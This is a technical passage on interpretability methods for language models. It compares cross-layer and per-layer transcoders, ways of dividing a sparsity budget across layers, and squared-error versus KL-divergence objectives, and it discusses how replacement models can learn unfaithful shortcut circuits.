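A transcoder can use fewer active features by computing the output differently from the original network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate. Two neurons per coordinate are enough, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned features that matched these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with the first three coordinates equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder then learned a feature for that specific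 input, although the original layer processes it like any other.

The new feature handles the repeated input with one active feature instead of three, which lowers L0 by 0.1 on average. A feature with activation $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ that writes $(1, 1, 1)$ would do this without error. If $x_1$ drops to 0.5, the correct output is $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but the feature writes $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition, so raising the penalty to lower L0 increased memorisation.

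Olah found that the memorised feature disappeared when training also penalised differences in how the two layers respond to small changes in the input. The remedy is promising, but Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs those responses.

Cross-layer transcoders can also take shortcuts across layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, argues that common sparsity penalties encourage them to turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used shows why:

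$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\|d_i\|\,a_i\bigr)$$

Here $\|d_i\|$ is the norm of feature $i$'s concatenated decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose the output at each of four layers takes one decoder vector of norm 1, and $c$ and the activations are all 1. Four separate features, one per layer, have a total penalty of $4\tanh(1)\lambda \approx 3.05\lambda$. A single feature that writes to all four layers has a norm of $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and a penalty of $\tanh(2)\lambda \approx 0.96\lambda$. Under TopK, the single feature counts as one active feature instead of four. These reductions are the same whether the later layers repeat the first layer's output or use it to compute something new. Only reconstruction error discourages replacing the four features with one, and only where the early feature fails to predict the later outputs.

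Applying the tanh to the length of each layer's decoder vector and then adding the results would remove the reduction in the penalty completely. Adding the lengths inside the tanh would raise the penalty only from 0.96 to 1.00, because the function has almost reached its maximum.

The paper tests the argument on a small network with a known circuit. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. Per-layer transcoders kept the second step because their first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output.

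We can build such a shortcut from four first-layer features. One has activation $\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$ and is active only for the inputs $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The other three do the same for the other combinations that should give "yes", so the first layer can write the final answer directly. An average input activates 1.25 features in total with or without the shortcut, so we cannot tell the two versions apart by L0. But their circuits make different predictions. If we switch off the comparison of $a$ and $b$ in the original network, the answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the shortcut version, the answer stays the same because it does not depend on that comparison.

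The replacement model is meant to show how the original network reached its answer. The original used two steps, so a one-step circuit is unfaithful even though a single-layer network could compute the same function. The shortcut also makes wrong predictions on new inputs. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the original second layer outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. Even perfect agreement on new inputs would not show that the shortcut is faithful, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer every time through different steps.

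A dictionary could gain a higher replacement score by leaving out a step that the model performs, because the shorter path has fewer chances to pick up influence from an error node. This weakens the case for judging dictionaries by their replacement scores.

The evidence from language models is less conclusive, because nobody knows their true circuits. For example, Gemma 2 2B continues the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs combine with features for forms of "sell". The cross-layer graph connects the output almost directly to features of individual early tokens, as if the model had memorised the text. Suppressing the verb-list features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The general features therefore affect the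 output, but the model might also rely on memory. The two dictionaries also differ in their training, not only in their architecture.

The distribution of active features across layers also fits the argument. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in each layer. Harmless merging of repeated features would also shift activity towards the early layers, so an uneven distribution is a reason to check for skipped steps but doesn't prove they exist. Researchers can check directly by blocking the connection between two layers in the original model. If the later layer only repeats the earlier one, the behaviour should continue, but if it uses the earlier result to compute something new, the behaviour should fail.

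## One budget of active features shared among 36 layers

A researcher who has chosen a total L0 for a cross-layer transcoder still has to divide it among the layers. The division affects what a graph can show, because a layer with no active features at a token can appear at that token only as an error node. In Cross-Layer TopK, Zhuo and colleagues fix the total and let training determine the division. In November 2026 they compared it with three other methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. Their main dictionaries have 32,768 features in each layer and a total budget of 360 active features per token.

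### Ranking features across layers

For each token, Cross-Layer TopK ranks all 1.2 million features in a single list and keeps the top 360. The score of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$s_i = a_i\,\bigl\|\,[\,d_i^{\,\ell\to\ell};\ d_i^{\,\ell\to\ell+1};\ \dots;\ d_i^{\,\ell\to 36}\,]\,\bigr\|$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation before selection, and the bracket concatenates the decoder vectors for the feature's own layer and every later one. The score is therefore the norm of the combined output the feature would write to those layers. Selected features keep their activations unchanged.

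Suppose there are three layers, a budget of three active features and four candidates:

| Feature | Layer | Activation | Decoder lengths for layers 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | –, 1, 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | –, 3, 4 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | –, –, 1 | 3 |

Cross-Layer TopK keeps A, C and B. Layer 3 then has no active feature of its own, so the dictionary rebuilds that layer's output from what A and C write there. Per-Layer TopK, which allows one feature in each layer, would keep A, C and D. If the features write at right angles to each other and at the correct strengths, each reduces the squared error by the square of its score. Keeping B instead of D therefore reduces the error by 16 instead of 9. Real features overlap, so the ranking is only approximately the best one.

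The score favours early features because they can write to more layers. A feature in layer 3 with a decoder vector of length 1 for each of the 34 layers it writes to has a total decoder length of $\sqrt{34} \approx 5.8$, whereas a similar feature in layer 36 has a total length of 1. This suits the training loss, which sums the squared errors of all layers after scaling their outputs to the same average length.

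Training starts with 3,600 active features per token and lowers the number to 360 over the first quarter of the run. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's advice, which is based on synthetic experiments where starting too high was safer than starting too low.

### Errors at equal and unequal budgets

All four methods in the comparison train cross-layer transcoders. "Per-Layer" means only that each layer has exactly ten active features.

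| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | – |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |

Only the first two rows have the same L0, and the difference between them is small. If Per-Layer TopK follows the power law that Zhuo and colleagues fitted for their own method, it would need about 17% more active features to match Cross-Layer TopK.

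The BatchTopK version shares one budget among all the tokens in a batch as well as all the layers. During training it had an FVU of 26.98%, slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK. In use, it replaces the batch ranking with a fixed threshold for each feature, and these thresholds are too high. Each threshold is the average of the feature's smallest surviving activation in each training batch, but the average leaves out batches in which the feature never fired, so it comes from the batches where the feature was most active. With these thresholds, L0 falls from 360 to 289 and FVU rises by 2.1 points. By the power law, the fall in L0 explains only about 0.8 points of that rise. The rest presumably comes from choosing worse features for each token.

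JumpReLU overshot its target L0 of 360 because the penalty from McDougall and colleagues weakens near the target. The extra active features make its result look better than it is. At an L0 of 452, the power law predicts an FVU of about 26.3% for Cross-Layer TopK, so the gap at equal L0 is nearly 6 points. The gap may come more from tuning than from JumpReLU itself, since 41% of its features were dead. Lindsey and colleagues found that JumpReLU worked best for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, although it needed more tuning than TopK. Their early results with a single TopK across all layers were competitive with the ordinary version.

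### Which layers get the features

With ten active features in every layer, the middle of the network is hardest to reconstruct. FVU is about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Cross-Layer TopK gives most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 active features, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16. The number then falls to 0.90 in layer 36. JumpReLU, which can also divide its features freely among layers, peaks in the same layer but ranges much more widely, from 1.35 to 28.49.

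Sharing one budget improves the first 27 layers and makes the last nine worse. Layers 15 to 19 improve by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, while layer 35 gets worse by 2.2. An average over all layers doesn't show this difference, and someone studying how a model makes its final choice of word may care most about the layers that got worse.

In an attribution graph for a ten-token prompt, we would expect about 144 feature nodes in layer 16 and nine in layer 36, compared with 100 in each under Per-Layer TopK. Layer 36 averages about 0.9 active features per token, so at least one token in ten has none there. For those tokens, any new step that the last MLP block performs must be attributed to earlier features or included in an error node.

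This matters because cross-layer transcoders can learn shortcuts. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in the online version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, treat a layer with active neurons but an L0 of zero as a particularly strong sign of skipped computation. They also measured how much each layer influenced the predicted token in graphs for Gemma 2 2B. All layers contributed about equally with per-layer transcoders, but almost all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

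The division in Qwen is less lopsided, since the layer with the most active features is in the middle. Layer 3 still has 13.8 active features despite being easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues give the same reason as Lange and colleagues, that early features can also write to later layers while using little more of the budget. Per-Layer TopK prevents empty layers, but it could also force spurious features into a layer that does very little. Zhuo and colleagues measured reconstruction and graph scores but did not intervene on the original model, so we can't tell from their results which division is more faithful to it.

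### The likeness to reverse water-filling

Cross-Layer TopK resembles reverse water-filling, which divides a budget of bits among components by how much error each bit removes. Both use one total and one cut-off, which in Cross-Layer TopK is the 360th-highest feature score. Both tend to give more to components that are harder to approximate. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features Cross-Layer TopK activates in a layer has a correlation of 0.85 with that layer's error under Per-Layer TopK.

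But water-filling leaves the same error in every component that receives any bits, while Cross-Layer TopK leaves layers 15 to 19 with several times the error of the first few. We should expect unequal errors from a power law. If a layer's FVU falls as $k^{-0.13}$, adding one feature lowers it by about $0.13 \times \text{FVU}/k$. For this reduction to be equal across layers, $k$ must be proportional to FVU, so the harder layers get more features and still end up with more error.

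Layers also affect one another. In water-filling, a component's share depends only on its own variance and the common water level, as Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness*. If layers were separate in this way and all followed the same power law, layer 3 would get at most about a third as many features as layer 16. It actually gets nearly as many, because its features also reduce the error in later layers. Several late layers, by contrast, get few features even though their FVU is around 25% under Per-Layer TopK, because features in earlier layers already rebuild part of their output.

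The estimate for layer 3 depends on the exponent being the same at every depth, which may not be true. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues fitted their scaling law for SAEs at a single layer.

### Replacement scores and the number of active features

Zhuo and colleagues built attribution graphs for 100 prompts with each dictionary. They kept only prompts where Qwen predicted the next token correctly but not trivially. For example, the token had to be rare and could not appear earlier in the prompt.

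| Method | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its 452 active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. The score also uses the absolute value of each contribution, which may add to the effect. Suppose a node receives 4 from features and 1 from an error node, so the features' share is 80%. If we add two features that contribute +2 and −2, the node's total input stays the same, but the features' share rises to 8/9, or 89%.

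The replacement score alone is therefore not enough to choose L0. A dictionary with enough active features to reproduce every MLP output exactly would get a perfect score, but its graphs would be unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced the score, use it as a guide, not as one of the "fundamental quantities to be optimized".

Comparing scores at the same L0 avoids this problem. Cross-Layer TopK then scores 0.040 higher than Per-Layer TopK, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to better reconstruction. But its average reconstruction error is only 2% lower in relative terms, while the share of influence that starts at error nodes is 9% lower. The location of the remaining error probably matters too, and path length might as well. Under the earlier approximation, in which the replacement score is completeness raised to the path length, the scores imply paths of about 4.7 steps for Cross-Layer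 TopK and 4.9 for Per-Layer TopK. Some of the improvement could therefore come from skipping steps, which is not clearly a good thing.

### A curve without a knee

The shape of the error curve does not determine which L0 to choose either. Zhuo and colleagues fitted a law in which FVU is proportional to $k^{-0.13}$ for average budgets of 5 to 20 active features per layer. Gao and colleagues' formula for SAEs on GPT-4 gives an exponent of about −0.14 for the same width and range of $k$, so the slow decline does not seem peculiar to Qwen or to transcoders.

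Under a power law, multiplying $k$ by a given factor reduces FVU by the same proportion wherever we start, so the curve from 50 to 200 has the same shape as the curve from 5 to 20. Any knee we see therefore comes from how we draw the plot. A common way to find a knee is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and take the point farthest below it. For the fitted law, this gives a $k$ of about 11 if the plot runs from 5 to 20, and about 26 if it runs from 5 to 80.

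Statisticians have the same trouble when they use a plot of error to choose the number of clusters in a dataset. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) warns that rescaling the axes or changing the range can move the apparent elbow, because the two axes measure different things. A pure power law has no real elbow, although well-separated clusters can produce one.

### The price that a choice of k implies

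To get a best $k$ from such a curve, we have to set a price $p$ on active features, as in rate-distortion theory. With FVU written as $c\,k^{-b}$, the quantity to minimise is

$$c\,k^{-b} + p\,k.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{b\,\text{FVU}}{k}, \qquad k^* = \left(\frac{b\,c}{p}\right)^{1/(1+b)}.$$

At $k = 10$, where FVU is 27.07%, the price is $0.13 \times 27.07/10 \approx 0.35$ percentage points. Choosing ten active features per layer is therefore optimal if one more per layer, or 36 more per token, is worth including only when it lowers FVU by at least 0.35 points. Halving the price raises the best $k$ by a factor of $2^{1/1.13} \approx 1.85$:

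| Price (points of FVU per extra feature per layer) | Best $k$ | Active features per token | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.4 | 195 | 29.3% |
| 0.35 | 10 | 360 | 27.1% |
| 0.18 | 18.5 | 665 | 25.0% |

These penalty weights differ by a factor of four, and the best values of $k$ cover almost the whole range that Zhuo and colleagues tested. A rough estimate of the weight therefore barely narrows the choice of $k$. But once the weight is known, a small mistake in $k$ does little harm. At a weight of 0.35, any $k$ from 7 to 14 keeps the sum of error and penalty within about a quarter of a point of the minimum.

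If we assume that the same exponent applies to other researchers' dictionaries, we can also calculate the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity that their choices imply. Per active feature per token, it is 0.010 points for Qwen, 0.012 for Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 0.017 for the dictionary for their 18-layer model. These values differ by less than a factor of two, although L0 differs by a factor of four. Researchers who choose L0 by looking at graphs may be making similar trade-offs on networks that are harder or easier to reconstruct. Three dictionaries are too few to be sure, especially as they also differ in width and training method.

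The best $k$ also changes with width. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU is proportional to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so doubling the width lowers FVU by about 11%, slightly more than doubling $k$ does. If the two laws can be multiplied, doubling the width with the same penalty per active feature lowers the best $k$ from 10 to about 9. They may not multiply, because in Gao and colleagues' formula widening the dictionary helps more when more features are active, which would push the best $k$ back up.

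Extrapolating beyond 20 active features per layer is riskier, because a fourfold range of $k$ cannot distinguish a pure power law from one that levels off. For example, a curve that flattens towards an FVU of 15%,

$$\text{FVU} = 15 + 12.07\,(k/10)^{-0.29},$$

stays within 0.15 points of the fitted law between 5 and 20. The two curves also imply the same price at $k = 10$. If we cut that price to a tenth, however, the pure power law puts the best $k$ at about 77 and the other curve puts it at about 60.

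## Activation error against changed predictions

The prices in the last section were in points of FVU, which counts an error of a given length equally in every direction. But later layers react strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so two errors of the same length can affect the model's predictions very differently. The standard measure of that effect is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

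$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of the next token $v$ in the original model and $q(v)$ is its probability in the copy. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

For a small activation error $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately a weighted squared error, $\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$, where the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to errors in each direction at that token. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this formula on 11 language models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22.

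In the earlier example, an MLP block's output was $(6, 3, 2, 1)$ and each feature wrote along one axis. Suppose the weights on the diagonal of $G$ are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, so the predictions are 50 times as sensitive to the last axis as to each of the others.

| Active features | Kept for squared error | FVU | KL | Kept for KL | FVU | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28% | 0.315 | 1 | 98% | 0.245 |
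| 2 | 6, 3 | 10% | 0.270 | 6, 1 | 26% | 0.065 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 2 | 2% | 0.250 | 6, 3, 1 | 8% | 0.020 |

To bring KL below 0.1, we need two features if we select them for KL, but all four if we select them for squared error.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split the activations of seven language models into components and learned which to keep. Selecting components for reconstruction kept 73% of them and left 21.5% of the variance unexplained. Selecting for low KL divergence kept only 6.6% and left 96% of the variance unexplained, but accuracy fell by just 0.8 percentage points. Some of the difference between the two results probably comes from using the same sparsity penalty for two losses with different scales.

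### Training a dictionary on predictions

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve predictions directly. They inserted each SAE's output into GPT-2 Small, ran the remaining layers and minimised the KL divergence plus an L1 penalty. They then measured the increase in *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\ln q(v)$ where $v$ is the token that actually comes next.

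| What training minimises, besides the L1 penalty | L0 | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at the SAE's own layer | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| KL | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| KL and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

Switching from squared error to KL reduced the L0 needed for the same loss by 60%. But with KL alone, activations in later layers differed much more from the originals, and runs from different random starts learned quite different features. The replacement model seemed to reach similar predictions through different computations. Adding the squared error at later layers largely fixed both problems but required about nine more active features.

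This kind of training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model. In *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on squared error and added KL only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20–50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the copy, usually matching or beating full end-to-end training. Small added layers gave about 60% of that improvement, and combining them with the KL training brought little further improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that is easy to correct.

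Changing the architecture can also improve predictions. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced *skip transcoders*, which add a linear map from the block's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The transcoders and SAEs were trained on squared error but compared by cross-entropy. On Gemma 2 2B with $k = 32$, a skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, while an SAE on the MLP output raised it by 1.60%. On Pythia-160M, the increases were 0.73% for a skip transcoder and 1.23% for a plain one, with similar interpretability scores. Doubling $k$ to 64 made the plain transcoder slightly worse, with an increase of 1.46%, so a higher L0 does not always improve predictions.

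L0 does not count the skip connection, a dense map that a complete explanation would have to include. Lindsey and colleagues' test on GPT-2 showed that the skip connection also may not improve attribution graphs.

### Pruned neurons as a replacement model

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski compare transcoders with a much simpler substitute, the model's own neurons with all but the $k$ most active set to zero. Most recent open models use *gated* neurons, which multiply two readings of the input:

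$$a_i = \phi(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)} \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w_{\text{up}}^{(i)} \cdot x$$

$\phi(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$ when $g_i$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g_i$ is very negative. If $g_i = 3$ and $u_i = 3$, the activation is about 9. If $u_i = -3$ instead, it is about −9, and the neuron writes the opposite vector.

The neuron also responds to different inputs in the two cases. A small change in $x$ changes the activation by about $u_i$ times the change in $g_i$ plus $g_i$ times the change in $u_i$. The neuron is therefore most sensitive along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ in the positive case and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ in the negative one. These directions are nearly at right angles, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 features.

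Pruning alone worked badly on Gemma 3 4B, giving a high KL and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the cause is the normalisation this model applies after each MLP block. Suppose the kept neurons produce a vector with a cosine of 0.4 to the full output, and the missing part is at right angles to the kept vector. Without normalisation, the error is $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$ of the output's squared length. Normalisation stretches the kept vector to the full output's length, which raises the error to $2 - 2 \times 0.4 = 120\%$.

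To correct this, they trained one linear map per layer on the pruned output, using both FVU and KL as losses. The map can be merged into the neurons' output vectors, so it does not increase L0. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL than transcoders at the same L0 across several models, but their FVU was still higher. Adding a skip connection reduced the FVU further but did not improve KL, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little for predictions.

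This comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the transcoders received no similar correction trained on KL. Karvonen's results suggest that such a correction would help them too. A fair test would train the same linear map on both.

The active neurons also take fewer bits to identify, which L0 does not measure. Specifying which 64 are active takes about 620 bits for 20,480 neurons, but about 856 bits for the 262,144 features of a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder. At equal L0, the pruned neurons therefore have a lower rate as well as a lower KL.

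### What transcoders do better

Transcoders are better than neurons at representing very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 *bigrams*, common word pairs such as "social security", on Gemma 3 4B. For each bigram, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each one most strongly. That text contained the bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

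The size of this advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained with the Matryoshka method but only 2.6% for a plain TopK one. Neurons reached 20.1% on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses a few of them for each token. Such models have far more neurons, which may allow some neurons to be more specific.

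Neurons performed as well as or better than transcoders on 113 standard probing tasks, such as detecting sentiment or a particular language. But probes on neurons also detected the bigrams well, even though the neurons did not represent them, so a good probing score does not show that a neuron represents the concept.

Neurons are also harder to read when they are weakly active. In one test, a language model was shown texts that activated two features and had to pick which feature a new text belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more when it used activations from the whole range. Raising $k$ admits weaker activations, so it may harm the readability of neurons more than that of transcoder features.

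At an L0 between 10 and 100, attribution graphs from Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores (the share of influence that avoids error nodes) than graphs from pruned neurons, even though the neurons were better by KL. Graphs from TopK transcoders did not score higher than those from pruned neurons.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. They looked for such features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

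Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but are active much more often than other features. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder with an L0 near 50, they are 7% of the features in the second half of the layers but 53% of the active ones. Across the 13 transcoders, their share of active features ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in seven.

The operating point affects the proportion of active features that are neuron features mainly in early layers. In the first half of the layers, neuron features make up 41% of active features in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder with an L0 near 150 and 22% in the sparser one. In the second half, the figures are 59% and 53%.

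In attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features, which are near-copies of neurons, account for 56–61% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers, whether pruning keeps 10 or 100 features per token. In the first third, their share falls from 25% to 13% as pruning keeps fewer features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different random starts to see which features are stable. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 78% of those were neuron features. Widening the dictionary to a million features raised the number that recurred to only 22,000, about half of them neuron features.

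In a JumpReLU transcoder dictionary of 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the stable features were therefore not neuron features, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. The claim that only neuron features are stable applies at most to their TopK transcoders.

They also compared the transcoder's *Jacobian*, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, with the MLP's. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of $d_f e_f^{\top}$ over the active features, where $d_f$ is a feature's decoder vector and $e_f$ its encoder vector. On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same value, while the other features alone gave about 0.05. In late layers, pruned neurons did better than the full transcoder.

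Neuron features have an advantage here because the MLP's own Jacobian is a sum over neurons. The other features could still have matched it together if they responded to changes as the MLP does, but they didn't match it. They may resemble the memorised feature in Olah's toy model, which responded wrongly when its input changed. However, the Jacobian covers only small changes, so it doesn't show what happens when a researcher switches a feature off.

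An experiment on arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that transcoder features can matter even if they don't closely match neurons. Removing 87 features involved in addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Of these, 63 closely matched neurons, and removing only those lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. But removing them together with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points, so they contribute to the answer once the features that match neurons are gone.

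### Preserving what a readout can recover

FVU and KL are not the only options. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, measures whether a linear readout trained on the reconstructions makes the same predictions as one trained on the original activations. With one activation vector per row of a matrix $X$, a regularised linear readout turns any list of targets $t$ into the predictions $K_X t$, where

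$$K_X = X\,(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The distortion is the squared difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$, where $K_{\hat{X}}$ is the same matrix computed from the reconstructions.

Deshpande's measure gives much more weight to weak directions than squared error does. Suppose one direction has a total squared size of $100n\lambda$ and another has $10n\lambda$. Under squared error, losing the first is ten times as bad as losing the second. Under Deshpande's measure, the penalties are $(100/101)^2 \approx 0.98$ and $(10/11)^2 \approx 0.83$, because a readout can recover both directions easily.

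Deshpande trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small on this measure combined with squared error, with $k = 32$. Squared error is still necessary because rotating all the activations would disrupt later layers but leave the readout measure at zero. In three paired runs, readout distortion fell by 10.6–11.4% while reconstruction error stayed about the same. The runs also show that average KL can improve while a specific behaviour gets worse. KL on ordinary text fell by 1–3%, but accuracy fell by 0.9–2.4 percentage points on a task that requires choosing the correct name to complete a sentence.

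### Squared error and KL as distortions

Shannon's $R(D)$ is defined for a given distortion measure, so replacing squared error with KL divergence gives a new curve with different optimal codes. A dictionary on the frontier for one measure may be far from the frontier for the other.

The best code can change when errors are weighted by their effect on predictions. For the earlier pair of independent Gaussian components, with variances of 4 and 1 and a budget of one bit, reverse water-filling under squared error assigns the bit to the first component. If the predictions are 16 times as sensitive to the second component, water-filling applies to the weighted variances, 4 and 16, and the bit goes to the second component.

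| Where the bit goes | Squared error | FVU | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 + 1 = 2 | 40% | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| Second component | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 85% | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In a language model, the formula's weights also change from token to token, and the formula becomes less accurate as errors grow. A replacement model makes fairly large errors in every layer, so we have to measure its KL directly.

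Even with KL, we still have to choose a penalty for active features. KL can be expressed in bits, as the extra bits needed to encode the next token using the copy's predictions. But minimizing the sum of these bits and the bits that encode the features would leave almost no active features. Naming one feature in Braun and colleagues' dictionary takes about 15 bits, while even random guessing would raise GPT-2 Small's cross-entropy by only about 11 bits. The penalty has to reflect how much a reader values accurate predictions.

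KL is the natural choice when the aim is to explain predictions on a known range of text. Picozzi also points out that squared error depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations. If we store the last number in $(6, 3, 2, 1)$ ten times larger and have later layers divide it by ten, the predictions stay the same, but the best single feature under squared error changes from the first to the last.

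Squared error makes more sense when researchers don't know what will matter. An activation error of length $\delta$ changes any linear readout with weights of length 1 by at most $\delta$. Keeping the error small therefore protects information that the model hardly uses on ordinary text but might use on unusual prompts. It also discourages the alternative routes that Braun and colleagues found with KL alone. Squared error can be misleading when one direction dominates the variance, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports FVU outside that direction as well as the effect on cross-entropy.

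Neither squared error nor KL is enough for attribution graphs, where the replacement model's response to changes matters. The earlier substitute of $3x$ for $x^2$ has zero squared error and zero KL at $x = 3$ but is wrong at $x = 4$. Testing the Jacobian or the effects of interventions can detect this.

Combining the two losses is a reasonable compromise, but it requires choosing another weight. Braun and colleagues tuned that weight by hand. Karvonen instead rescaled KL in each batch to equal the squared error, because the ratio between them varied from 50 to 1,000 across models, layers and normalisation choices. This makes training easier to set up, but equal weighting is a convention.

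## Circuits and the features near the selection cutoff

Whatever loss is used to train a dictionary, its selection rule sets a cutoff between the weakest feature it keeps and the strongest one it drops. A feature just above the cutoff becomes a node in the attribution graph, and one just below it becomes part of an error node. Some parts of a reported circuit therefore depend on where the cutoff falls.

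A researcher can move the cutoff by raising $k$ in an already trained TopK dictionary, which admits the features that were just below the cutoff. Training a new dictionary at a different $k$ also moves the cutoff, but it changes the features themselves.

### Raising k in a fixed dictionary

With a fixed dictionary, we can work out most of how raising $k$ changes the graph. The corrected copy that researchers trace matches the original model at every layer, so the encoders receive the same inputs for any $k$. Features that were already active keep their activations, and the direct edges between them stay the same because each is an activation times a fixed dot product. Raising $k$ only adds nodes and moves their contributions out of the error nodes. In the earlier example with the output $(6, 3, 2, 1)$, going from two active features to three changes the error node from $(0, 0, 2, 1)$ to $(0,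 0, 0, 1)$.

The published graph can still change in other ways, because pruning ranks nodes by their share of total influence and new nodes change those shares. The argument also holds only for modest increases in $k$. Gao and colleagues found that the error starts to rise again soon after $k$ passes its trained value.

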